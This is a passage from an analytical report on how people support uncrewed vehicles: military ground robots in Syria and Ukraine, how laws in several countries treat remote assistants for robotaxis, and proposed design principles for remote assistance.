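Soldiers escort a vehicle mainly to keep its crew alive, and an uncrewed vehicle has no crew. Sending four soldiers to walk beside a robot puts them at risk to save a machine, so a commander may sensibly prefer to lose the robot.

Poor vision remains a problem and may get worse. A tank commander can open the hatch and look around, at some risk, but a robot's operator usually sees only what the cameras show. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) points out that the camera sits low, so the operator also needs a reconnaissance drone to see the situation from above. A drone can see over walls but not into cellars, which infantry also used to check.

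An onboard crew also does a lot of support work, such as clearing a jammed gun or freeing a track from wire, and it can keep fighting when the radio fails. A remotely driven robot has no driver once its link fails. Replacing the crew with a remote operator therefore gives the enemy two new targets, the link and the operator.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 carries a 30 mm cannon and machine guns, and its operators were meant to control it from up to 3 kilometres away. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described its trials in Syria to a conference in St Petersburg. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises the findings.

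Among low-rise buildings, the operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away, between a tenth and a sixth of the intended distance. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. These counts do not give a failure rate because Bendett does not report how many hours the vehicle worked. The two long losses are more serious because a robot that freezes for a minute may survive, but 90 minutes is enough time for the enemy to destroy it or strip its weapons.

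Bendett doesn't say why the links were lost. Buildings may have been the cause, since they block and reflect radio signals, and taller buildings would presumably have made the problem worse. Jamming is another possible cause.

Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the control range was the distance from the forward command post, so the short range also put the operators at risk. At 400 metres, they were within range of rifles and machine guns, and an attacker on foot could reach them in about five minutes. Three kilometres back, they would have been out of range of rifles and most machine guns. An enemy with the right equipment can also locate a control station by its radio signals. The operators therefore need thick walls, guards and an escape route, and the infantry who no longer escort the vehicle have to protect them instead.

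The Uran-9 also had faults that a better link would not have fixed. Its cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. The cannon could fire only when the vehicle was stationary, the suspension and rollers gave trouble, and one of the optical systems produced false signals. Anisimov advised using such robots against fixed, well-defended positions, preferably once and from a standstill. He said they should have repair crews close by and never operate alone. He also expected that uncrewed ground systems would be unable to take an effective part in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 at the earliest.

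This is one researcher's report, and Bendett qualifies it with "if true". But a defence ministry employee had little reason to exaggerate a Russian weapon's failures. The forecast has held up less well than the findings. Ukraine was using ground robots in assaults by 2024, though these were small, cheap machines, not robot tanks.

### A supply run in Ukraine

Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, gives the clearest published account of how a robot gets its support. Watling, who works for the British defence institute RUSI, observed several of Ukraine's more capable units and interviewed their staff, so the account probably flatters the average. A supply run or an evacuation goes roughly like this:

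1. The robot waits 2 to 5 kilometres behind the forward positions, where it can serve several of them. A maintenance team digs itself in further forward than the drivers.
2. During the day, planners use pictures from drones and other sensors to prepare a supply run. They choose a drop-off point some way from the soldiers, so that an enemy who tracks the robot does not find them.
3. At night, a driver in the brigade's rear area takes the robot forward over a remote connection.
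4. Drones watch the area around the robot. If the enemy spots it, the driver stops or pulls into cover.
5. The soldiers unload the supplies or load a casualty. A wounded soldier often reaches the medical post two to three hours after the robot arrives.

This arrangement avoids the Uran-9's worst problem by keeping the driver far from the fighting, but it increases the delay. Watling considers a two-second video delay tolerable for a ground robot moving at 12 to 15 km/h, whereas the pilot of a small attack drone would probably crash with the same delay.

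At 15 km/h a robot covers about 8 metres in two seconds. That may not matter on a farm track, but in a street full of rubble it can be the distance to the next corner or crater. Tesla's remote drivers have hit fences and bins at this speed or less. The tolerance Watling describes probably doesn't carry over to a dense city unless the robot moves very slowly, which leaves it exposed for longer.

Relays extend the radio link to a ground robot. Reconnaissance drones can pass on signals, and heavy bomber drones can set relays down where terrain blocks a direct connection. But the enemy can shoot at or jam each relay.

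Jamming enemy drones to protect a ground robot can also cut the robot off from its driver if the timing is wrong. Ukrainian units jam the frequencies that enemy drones use, but Watling found that jamming also degrades their own systems and that units have to coordinate it down to the platoon level.

### How many robots does a delivery take?

Ground robots rely on batteries, generators, chargers, spare parts, support vehicles, instructors and maintenance staff, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most armed robots last only about 24 hours before the battery runs out or the enemy finds and destroys them.

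One Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions four out of five robots never reach their destination, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. At that rate, a delivery takes five robots on average, and a unit would have to send 11 to have at least a 90% chance of one getting through, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently. Such losses show why armies want cheap robots. But this is one officer's figure for bad conditions, and a typical run must go better, or units would have given up on robots.

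Units clearly find the effort worthwhile. Defence24 reports that Ukraine's defence ministry had logged nearly 168,000 logistics missions by October 2026. The number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a BBC report that robots carried up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk in November 2025. Pokrovsk is a city, so this is probably the nearest thing to large-scale robot support in urban fighting, although the figure covers positions around the city as well as any inside it.

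Armour can partly replace an escort. In November 2025, Ukrainian medics sent a robot to fetch a badly wounded soldier who had been stuck in an occupied settlement for more than a month. According to Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*, the robot drove 64 kilometres in just under six hours. A drone dropped a munition on it on the way back, but the soldier was lying in an armoured capsule and survived.

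### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, without sending infantry forward. The brigade used dozens of ground robots and small attack drones, according to Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who writes about the war. Some of the robots watched the enemy, others cleared mines, and others fired machine guns.

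Only robots went forward in what people often call a robot-only assault, but people operated the vehicles and the drones. Planning had begun in July, five months earlier, and covered maintenance, training, terrain and jamming. Larger drones laid mines, kept watch and relayed signals, while smaller ones found targets for the ground robots. The US Army's training command counted more than 50 uncrewed systems in the attack. War on the Rocks reports that in June 2025 the command recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones.

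Ryan does not report robot losses or who held the ground afterwards. Radio and drones are also much easier to use in a village on the edge of farmland than in a street of apartment blocks.

A smaller attack reported in July 2026 followed the same pattern. Ukrainian robots with heavy machine guns fired on Russian positions while reconnaissance drones directed the fire. A Russian soldier ran for a nearby building, and an attack drone hit him. The Ukrainian unit told reporters that all its ground robots came back, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. The Russian defence ministry confirmed only that Ukraine had used two armed robots in the Orikhiv area, possibly in the same attack.

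### Forty-five days in one position

Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that in late 2025 one robot armed with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. Mykola Zinkevych, a corps officer, said that only the robot was at the position. Kirichenko reports that the robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours.

That adds up to about 22 rounds of servicing. Kirichenko does not report whether the robot drove back for them or a crew came forward. If it drove back, the position was empty for a while every second day. If a crew came forward, soldiers made the dangerous trip about 22 times, though this is still far safer than living there for six weeks. Either way, an observant enemy could learn the schedule the robot depended on.

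The claim comes only from the corps, which promotes its robots heavily. It is plausible, because a machine gun that covers an open approach can deter an attack without doing much. Holding a building is harder because an attacker can come through a wall or stairwell that the robot's camera does not cover, and somebody then has to go in and look.

### The assault by 28 robots

The largest reported robot assault seems to have failed. On 28 October 2026, according to accounts based on Russian material, Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defence24 gives the weapons that a Russian military channel described:

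| Robots | Weapon | What each could do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Two single-shot AT4 launchers | Fire twice, then wait for a person to rearm it |
| 2 | An automatic grenade launcher | Keep firing until its belt ran out |
| 8 | An explosive charge | Blow itself up once |

The Russian channel claimed that reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones then stopped them by crashing into them or dropping munitions. Adevărul writes that Russian sources also told reporters the robots had no air cover. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. Axe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, an article for a Ukrainian outlet, that the Russian drones had won this time. The outlet had no motive to invent a Ukrainian defeat, but Axe may have relied on the same Russian footage.

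The claim that the robots had no drones above them is Russian, and Defence24 treats the part played by Ukrainian drones and infantry as an open question. There may have been drones, but not enough to protect the robots. If there were none, the robots lacked the support that the US training command had recommended a year earlier. That would also be a departure from the same corps's own practice. The corps said it used jamming to hold back Russian drones while its robots advanced in Operation Vivaldi, its offensive around Lyman that autumn.

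The number of vehicles may also have hurt the attackers. Twenty-eight vehicles are harder to hide than three, and someone has to keep them from bunching up or colliding while the enemy jams their links.

### Which of these cases were urban?

Hardly any of the famous cases took place in a city, and most rest on one side's word.

| Case | Setting | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 trials, Syria | Low-rise urban areas | A Russian defence ministry researcher |
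| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Near villages | The Ukrainian side, with a later US Army assessment |
| Robot attack that ended in a surrender, summer 2025 | A trench in a grassy valley | Ukrainian video and officers |
| 45-day position, late 2025 | A front-line position in eastern Ukraine | Ukrainian officers |
| Machine-gun robots, July 2026 | Russian positions with a building nearby | A Ukrainian unit, partly confirmed by Russia |
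| 28 robots, October 2026 | Near Lyman, exact place unknown | Russian channels |

Gaza has the dense streets, tunnels and rubble that the other cases lack, but outsiders can verify little about how robots were used there. Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026), in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, compare ground robots in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine and give the evidence from Gaza a low rating. They could not establish how many robots Israel used there, how often, or with what effect. They use Gaza mainly to illustrate the conditions a robot would face in a city.

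News organisations have reported that Israeli forces sent remotely operated bulldozers ahead of troops to clear routes. They also reported that in 2025 Israeli forces drove old armoured carriers packed with explosives into Gaza City by remote control and detonated them among the buildings. These reports show that remotely driven vehicles can carry out demolition in a dense city, but they provide little evidence on whether a robot can search a building or tell who is inside.

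### What ten practitioners would use robots for

Böhm and colleagues also asked ten military practitioners to pick up to three roles with the most potential for use in the short term.

| Role | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Logistics and resupply | 9 of 10 |
| Evacuating casualties | 5 |
| Bomb disposal and engineering | 5 |
| Direct fire support | 2 |
| Expendable explosive robot | 1 |
| Autonomous attack or replacing infantry | 0 |

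The practitioners also rated eight statements from 1 to 5. The two with the strongest support, both at 4.9, were that robots near the front should be cheap, modular and easy to repair, and that armies should develop them together with drones, reconnaissance and digital command systems.

The researchers stress that ten people is a very small sample. The statements also came from the researchers' own conclusions, and every one scored at least 4.3, so the scores may reflect politeness as well as judgement. The choice of roles is more informative because it forced people to leave something out. But the question was about the short term, so someone who expects robots to storm buildings in ten years would still have had good reason to choose logistics.

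The ranking matches practice in Ukraine, where units use ground robots for far more supply runs than assaults. It also fits the evidence on jamming, which completely cut the connection to a ground robot in tests cited by Böhm and colleagues. A lost link does less harm on a supply run, where some water and batteries go undelivered, than halfway through an assault, where it leaves a gap in the attack.

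### Should the robots go first?

Many people who use or promote military robots want them at the front of an attack. Ryan quotes an article that says "The robots go to the enemy first," since this protects the infantry. Zinkevych told reporters that it is better to throw in metal than people. According to a Reuters report retold by Mint, the Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026, and its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says infantry now does only about 10% of the work it did before drones filled the sky.

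Others argue that robots cannot replace infantry. Watling writes that infantry ultimately hold ground. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that ground robots will have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. Kirichenko and the Lowy Institute both say urban fighting still needs soldiers, who have to clear buildings after Russian troops slip into a town. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, accepts that robots already save lives but says the technology is not good enough to replace people at scale.

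These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about who arrives first and the other is about who has to come eventually. The attacks Watling describes satisfy both. Drones spend several days finding the enemy, cutting off its supplies and wearing it down. Robots with mounted weapons then move up to one side of the planned route and hold their fire. When the assault begins, the robots pin down the defenders while armoured vehicles bring infantry forward to clear the positions with grenades. Two commanders who use this method put their losses at 5 to 10%, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults without it. Estimates from two commanders judging their own method are weak evidence, but the order of events makes sense.

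Robots are also suited to going first because they can draw fire, as tanks did in Hue. A robot can make the enemy reveal its position without anyone dying. This works only if someone is watching when the enemy fires and can act on it, so the robot still needs the drone above or the infantry behind.

In a city, a wrecked robot in a narrow street also obstructs everyone behind it. Cities also make it harder to replace infantry, who under the old rule went in front because they could look into doorways and windows. Drones have taken over much of that task outdoors, but far less of it indoors, where walls weaken the signal and doors are shut. Indoors therefore seems to me the wrong place to begin removing soldiers.

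The dispute is about how many soldiers an army can do without. Biletskyi's target of replacing a third of the corps's soldiers with robots would be a useful test if the corps published which jobs the robots took over, because replacing soldiers who carry water is very different from replacing those who clear houses.

### What army trials have found

US trials support parts of both views, though few tested armed robots among buildings. Between 2017 and 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA tested swarms of small air and ground robots in mock towns on military bases. In the largest experiments, one commander could supervise more than 100 robots because the commander gave orders to groups and did not drive any of the robots. Researchers estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and found that it often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The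 robots mostly gathered information and did not come under real fire.

A 2020 RAND Corporation tabletop exercise was less encouraging about remote control. In *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, Wallace and Mills describe an infantry company with armed robots attacking a defended position in the Baltic states. In the first round, operators could control a robot only with a direct line of sight and no enemy jamming, and each control vehicle could handle just two robots, so the attackers could not concentrate them. In the second round, the robots were fully autonomous and always did what the players wanted, so they predictably did better.

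The exercise was not set in a town, where the line-of-sight condition would be much harder to meet because every street corner blocks the view. Wallace and Mills, who worked on the Army's robot programme, argued for fielding robots without waiting for full autonomy. They wanted uncrewed vehicles to make first contact with the enemy, well ahead of the soldiers.

The escort rule has exceptions, at least for a surprise attack on a defence that is not ready. Johnstone and Jordan describe a training exercise in which a US company of nine tanks attacked Razish, a mock town in the Californian desert, four times. In the first attack, its only infantry support was whatever defenders it could find already in the town. The company succeeded every time with few simulated casualties. However, it belonged to the regiment that plays the enemy there and knows the ground well, and Jordan has commanded a company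 in the same squadron. An enemy who was ready, as in Grozny, would be a harder test.

Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK plans to invest in UGVs in context of Ukraine experience* that in June 2026 Britain's defence secretary confirmed funding for ground robots. This spending decision does not show how such robots would perform in a town.

### Who decides to fire?

A person usually decides when an armed ground robot fires. Böhm and colleagues note that many ground systems in Ukraine remain mainly under remote control, so the operator sees the target on a screen and pulls the trigger. It is harder to decide what the robot should do if it loses its link to the operator. A robotaxi that loses its link should usually drive itself somewhere safe. An armed robot could do that too, but if it kept firing, it would be selecting targets without a person's decision.

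The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials. The original 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets when communications fail. Britain's 2022 policy, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as flexible as the US policy.

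Critics want firmer limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot make the judgements that the laws of war require, and that nobody may be accountable when they kill unlawfully. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also called for limits on where other autonomous weapons can be used, such as only where no civilians are present, which would keep them out of most towns.

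The military argument for autonomy is that jamming makes remote control unreliable just when soldiers depend on it. The Uran-9's 19 losses of control illustrate the problem. But autonomy also has to work, and Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems. In 2025, an experienced Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that the unit's pilots would never use automatic target lock while they still had a video link, because it made most attacks much less effective. It helped mainly against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas. Software may have improved since, but a civilian carrying a water can through a ruined street has no regular outline and is much harder to recognize than an antenna.

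A human operator does not solve the problem either. The operator of a ground robot may see somebody step out of a cellar only through a low camera, and with a delay. The remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer even when looking at a stationary school bus. People fully controlled the explosive carriers driven into Gaza City, but the blasts were large enough to endanger anyone still in the surrounding buildings.

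Soldiers on foot can also shout a warning, look at someone's hands and take prisoners. Robots can do some of this with help. In the attack in the summer of 2025, Ukraine sent several robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, towards a Russian trench. A drone dropped a bomb, one robot drove in and blew up, and the others stayed back and watched. Then the men inside held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The operators could read it, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines.

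## What do laws require of the people and companies providing support?

Most laws on driverless vehicles make a company or the vehicle's keeper responsible for the driving, and they regulate remote assistants lightly. California's new rules don't stop someone in the Philippines with a Philippine driving licence from advising a car in San Francisco. Germany has regulated the exchange between the vehicle and the person assisting it in detail since 2021. Britain's full licensing scheme and China's national safety standard don't take effect until 2027.

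| | California | Germany | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Rules adopted April 2026, with more duties from July 2028 | Driverless vehicles since 2021, remote driving since December 2025 | Act passed in 2024, full scheme due in late 2027 | National standard from July 2027, city rules already in force |
| Who answers for the driving | The company that holds the permit | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault | The authorised company and a licensed operator | Depends on ordinary traffic and product law |
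| Who may assist | Anyone with a driving licence and the right training | A technically qualified supervisor | Left to operator licensing | Remote safety officers, under city rules |
| Where they may sit | Anywhere; remote drivers in the US from July 2028 | The Act names no place | Left to operator licensing | Varies by city |
| Time limit | 30 seconds to answer an emergency official | "Without undue delay" | Left to operator licensing | Shanghai: 15 minutes to send staff to a stuck vehicle |
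| Records | Crashes, immobilised vehicles, system failures, violations | Approved manoeuvres, interventions, latency | Left to regulations | Shanghai: serious crashes |
| If the link fails | The company must have a plan | The vehicle must stop safely by itself | A general safety test | The June 2026 draft reportedly barred reliance on remote help |

### California treats advice and driving differently

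California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised its rules on 28 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver needs a state permit and three years with a valid licence. Anyone who has caused a crash that injured somebody, or been convicted of drink-driving in the past ten years, is ineligible. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and a certificate from the company for each type of request. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends both sets of requirements to commercial services.

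The California DMV first proposed permits for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped them after companies objected that assistants do not perform the driving task. The department added that assistants may come and go often, so individual permits would burden the industry.

Koopman disputes the companies' objection, and the DMV's own definitions partly support Koopman's position. Under these definitions, recognising and classifying objects is part of driving, and anyone who performs part of the driving in real time is a remote driver. Read literally, that could include the assistant who misjudged the Austin school bus. The DMV plainly didn't intend this, because it defines an assistant separately as someone who gives information or advice. But it also requires every assistant to be able to stop the vehicle in its path and keep it there, which is hard to describe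 as advice.

The strictest deadlines are meant to protect emergency crews. Since 1 July 2026, a company that applies to test driverless cars has had to certify that support staff will answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Within two minutes of an official's request, the company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area.

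No such deadline applies when the car itself requests help. The company only has to describe how it sets the number of assistants available. The rules on lost connections require a backup network and constant monitoring of the link, but they also leave it to the company to describe what the vehicle will do when the link fails.

Companies must now give the DMV some of the information they withheld from Senator Markey. An application for driverless operation must include average and maximum latency, which Aurora and Tesla both declined to give him. The public may still not learn how often cars need help, since that isn't among the reports Covington lists.

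Police can now send a company a notice when they see one of its cars break a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The notice goes to the company even if an assistant's wrong answer caused the violation. The DMV can revoke the permit of a company whose vehicles pose an unreasonable risk.

Another law, SB 1246, will apply from 1 July 2028. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version would have required remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a California licence, and would have set a staffing ratio for passenger services. The enacted version applies the location and licence rules only to remote drivers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). These rules will change little at first, because Waymo is the only one of Markey's seven companies with overseas staff, and those staff do not drive.

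Other parts of SB 1246 respond more directly to the blackout. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they might have at once. This requirement does not cover having enough people to answer, which Waymo lacked. In a fleetwide failure, companies must immediately tell emergency dispatchers where their cars are. They must also give the DMV quarterly data on how quickly their local technicians respond, and the DMV will publish summaries.

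### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving function but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop and send the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre with enough data to judge it. Motional's cars send requests for help in much the same way.

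The Act also requires what the American companies promised Markey. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. Like the promise, this requirement protects only against dangers the vehicle detects.

Under the Act, if the radio link breaks, the vehicle must stop itself in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. A car that could still drive would break this rule if it stopped in a fast lane, as cars did in Wuhan. The Act sets no minimum length for the break, so taken literally, it would require a car to pull over for even a brief gap in coverage.

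A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, as well as a driving licence. Technical training makes sense for someone who diagnoses faults, but it is less clear that it helps with simple checks, such as seeing whether a bus has its lights on.

Germany requires more record-keeping than California. The person or firm that runs the vehicle, called the keeper, must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and connection data such as latency, and give these records to the federal vehicle authority on request. The authority can therefore find out how often people help a fleet, but the public cannot.

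A separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025, allows remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial. Unlike the technical supervisor, the remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver and has a driver's duties.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its scheme still depends on regulations. A company that seeks authorisation for a vehicle will be responsible for how the vehicle drives. When nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator will have to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Rules on staffing, training and location would naturally go in the operator's licence. The government planned to permit small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

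Under the Act, a company that gives false safety information or withholds safety information can be guilty of a crime, and so can its senior managers. The penalties are heavier if someone is killed or badly hurt. The United States has used general criminal law in such cases. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay $500,000.

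The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 come in two versions. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Britain and Germany. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States and China, which have to write it into their own law. New UN regulations usually take effect about half a year after the UN notifies its members, which in this case would probably be early 2027. Both versions cover the vehicle and its manufacturer, but each country still decides who may work as a remote assistant and who pays after a crash.

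A November 2026 draft of the official guidance on these rules may affect the argument over who is driving. It lets a system combine its sensor data with outside information, such as maps, and still count as driving in real time, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Companies could argue that an assistant's answer is also outside information. But the guidance isn't binding, and maps don't contain answers to questions about one particular bus. China, the United States, Britain and four other members have asked to start work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

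### China's standard and its city rules

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took comments on a near-final draft until 24 June, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

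That draft reportedly barred a system from relying on remote help when communication fails. The need for such a rule was obvious after Wuhan. Whether the final standard includes it is unconfirmed, because the announcements cover the standard's scope and dates but not its wording on lost connections. Even if the rule is included, companies have until next July to comply.

City rules are more specific about people. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default and, with approval, let one officer cover up to three. They also require companies to send staff to a stuck driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, also requires at least one officer for every three vehicles. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, whose compiler used language models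 to prepare it and warns readers to check the official texts.

With about 43 cars per assistant, Waymo could not run its service this way in Shanghai.

In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to apply existing law when deciding liability for crashes involving automated vehicles. Victims can still sue a manufacturer over a defect, and courts can order companies to produce complete driving records. In a dispute about remote advice, the power to order records may be more useful than the right to sue over a defect, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. A draft traffic law with nine articles on automated vehicles had its first reading in August.

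### Markey's case against overseas assistants

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines because messages take longer to reach them, foreign law may govern how they protect data, and they have not passed an American driving test. The office calls a driving licence the most basic proof that someone knows the rules of the road.

Waymo's main defence is that its remote assistants only advise, while a US-based team deals with collisions and the police, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told Senator Markey that network quality affects latency more than distance does. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay overseas.

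An extra tenth of a second is a weak reason to bring the work home when the staff only give advice, although the office is right about the figures.

The argument about licences is better, although a licence is only a rough measure of what an assistant knows. American traffic law varies by state, and assistants work across several states. Motional has a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and nothing suggests that they judge scenes less well than other assistants. A test on the rules of each city an assistant serves would measure the relevant knowledge more directly. California requires training and assessment for each type of request, but its rules for assistants do not mention local traffic law.

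Jurisdiction is the strongest of Markey's concerns. An American investigator can compel a witness in Michigan to testify far more easily than one in Manila. A regulator could partly address this by requiring companies to keep the video, the question and the answer from every session, wherever the assistant works.

### What Washington has done since

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and promised a bill on assistants' location, latency, qualifications and reporting. No federal rule on these points had followed by early November 2026. The transport department's national strategy of 3 September creates no binding duties, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), though the strategy announces early work on performance standards for automated driving.

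The proposal that goes furthest in regulating remote work is a US House bill on lorries. It would require remote staff to be in the United States and hold a commercial driving licence, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The requirement applies to drivers and assistants "who actually perform the driving task". Companies maintain that assistants never perform that task, so they could argue that the requirement does not cover assistants. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, although its headline implies that the whole House passed it.

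In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Who should answer for a wrong instruction?

Suppose the car in Austin had hit a child after the assistant wrongly answered "No". Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, so the police would cite Waymo. Compensation would be harder to get because the family would have to show that the company or the assistant was careless, or that the product was defective. Waymo could also argue about which of its safeguards should have caught the mistake.

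In Germany, the keeper would owe compensation up to a legal limit without anyone having to prove whose error it was. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be personally liable for carelessness. British law has a similar effect. If a vehicle was driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

*Regulating Robotaxis*, by Smith and Wansley, argues that a fleet owner can comply with complex rules better than millions of individual motorists can. The paper doesn't discuss wrong instructions, but the same reasoning supports putting the burden for them on companies rather than on remote assistants. The company writes the question, chooses the camera view, sets the time pressure and decides whether one answer is enough, while the assistant sees the car for a few seconds and controls none of these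 things.

Smith and Wansley also argue for acting soon, because rules become harder to impose once a service is popular, as cities learned from Uber. They expect a few companies to dominate the market. If one company carried much of a city's traffic, a regulator might hesitate to suspend its permit even after serious failures, which would weaken the main penalty in California.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that a remote driver should remain liable as a driver, while the company should answer for problems beyond the driver's control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. It also recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law there. This approach is attractive because no company procedure fully excuses a remote driver who is drunk or watching a film.

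Only the safety operator was convicted over the Uber crash in Tempe, which shows the danger of relying on individual blame. A remote assistant would be even easier to blame, because they would struggle to contest the company's records and might be on another continent.

Some companies could also avoid liability by hiring assistants as independent contractors. American employers are usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but often not for an independent contractor's. California lets companies use contractors as assistants. It also requires companies to prove that they can pay damages, but this helps a victim only once a court has found the company liable.

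The German approach to compensation seems the fairest when an assistant only advises the vehicle, since an injured person should not have to find out whether the software or the assistant misread a signal. It still allows punishment for an assistant who lies or ignores the screen. For an honest mistake made in a few seconds, losing the certificate is probably a sufficient penalty. Remote drivers are a harder case because they choose the speed and direction themselves, but the person who steered a Tesla into a fence at 8 mph was working with cameras, delays and a speed limit that the company chose.

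## Which design principles have been proposed, and how well are they supported?

Researchers broadly agree on how people and machines should support autonomous vehicles, but most of their evidence comes from incidents and aviation. Few experiments compare ways of supporting a fleet. The best-supported principle is that a vehicle should stay safe when nobody answers its request for help.

### Where the advice comes from

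Missy Cummings published five lessons from military drones in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in March 2026. Cummings was a US Navy pilot for nine years and saw accidents in which pilots were unsure whether they or the computer were in control, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). As a doctoral student, Cummings later sat beside drone operators in their trailers to study their work. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises the lessons:

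- Delay makes it hard to control a vehicle remotely.
- Confusing controls cause mistakes. In one case, operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile.
- Operators are overwhelmed when many drones need attention and bored when none does.
- Training has to match the skills the job needs. The military changed its training once it understood these better.
- A drone needs a plan for losing contact, such as flying to a safe area or landing.

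These lessons from drones rest on long experience and many crashes, but a robotaxi that loses contact has traffic behind it, while a drone usually has empty sky around it.

Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, breaks successful help down into five steps:

1. The software recognises an unusual situation and reduces the danger.
2. It calls for help over a reliable connection.
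3. A skilled assistant is available, with a triage process to decide who gets help first.
4. The assistant works out what is happening.
5. The assistant has the authority to act, or can pass the problem to somebody who does.

If each step worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work about 90% of the time. As long as the first step worked, most failures would only cause a delay, because the car would already have reduced the danger and could wait.

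Britain's main guide to the human side of this work is BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), known as BSI Flex 1887. It covers selecting, training and managing remote operators, keeping them competent, and designing their workstations. Researchers at Coventry University drafted the first version from their own expertise and feedback from industry leaders, according to Future Transport News' *Coventry University develops new standards for autonomous vehicles*. The guide was written for testing and advanced trials ahead of early deployment, not for a fleet of thousands of cars.

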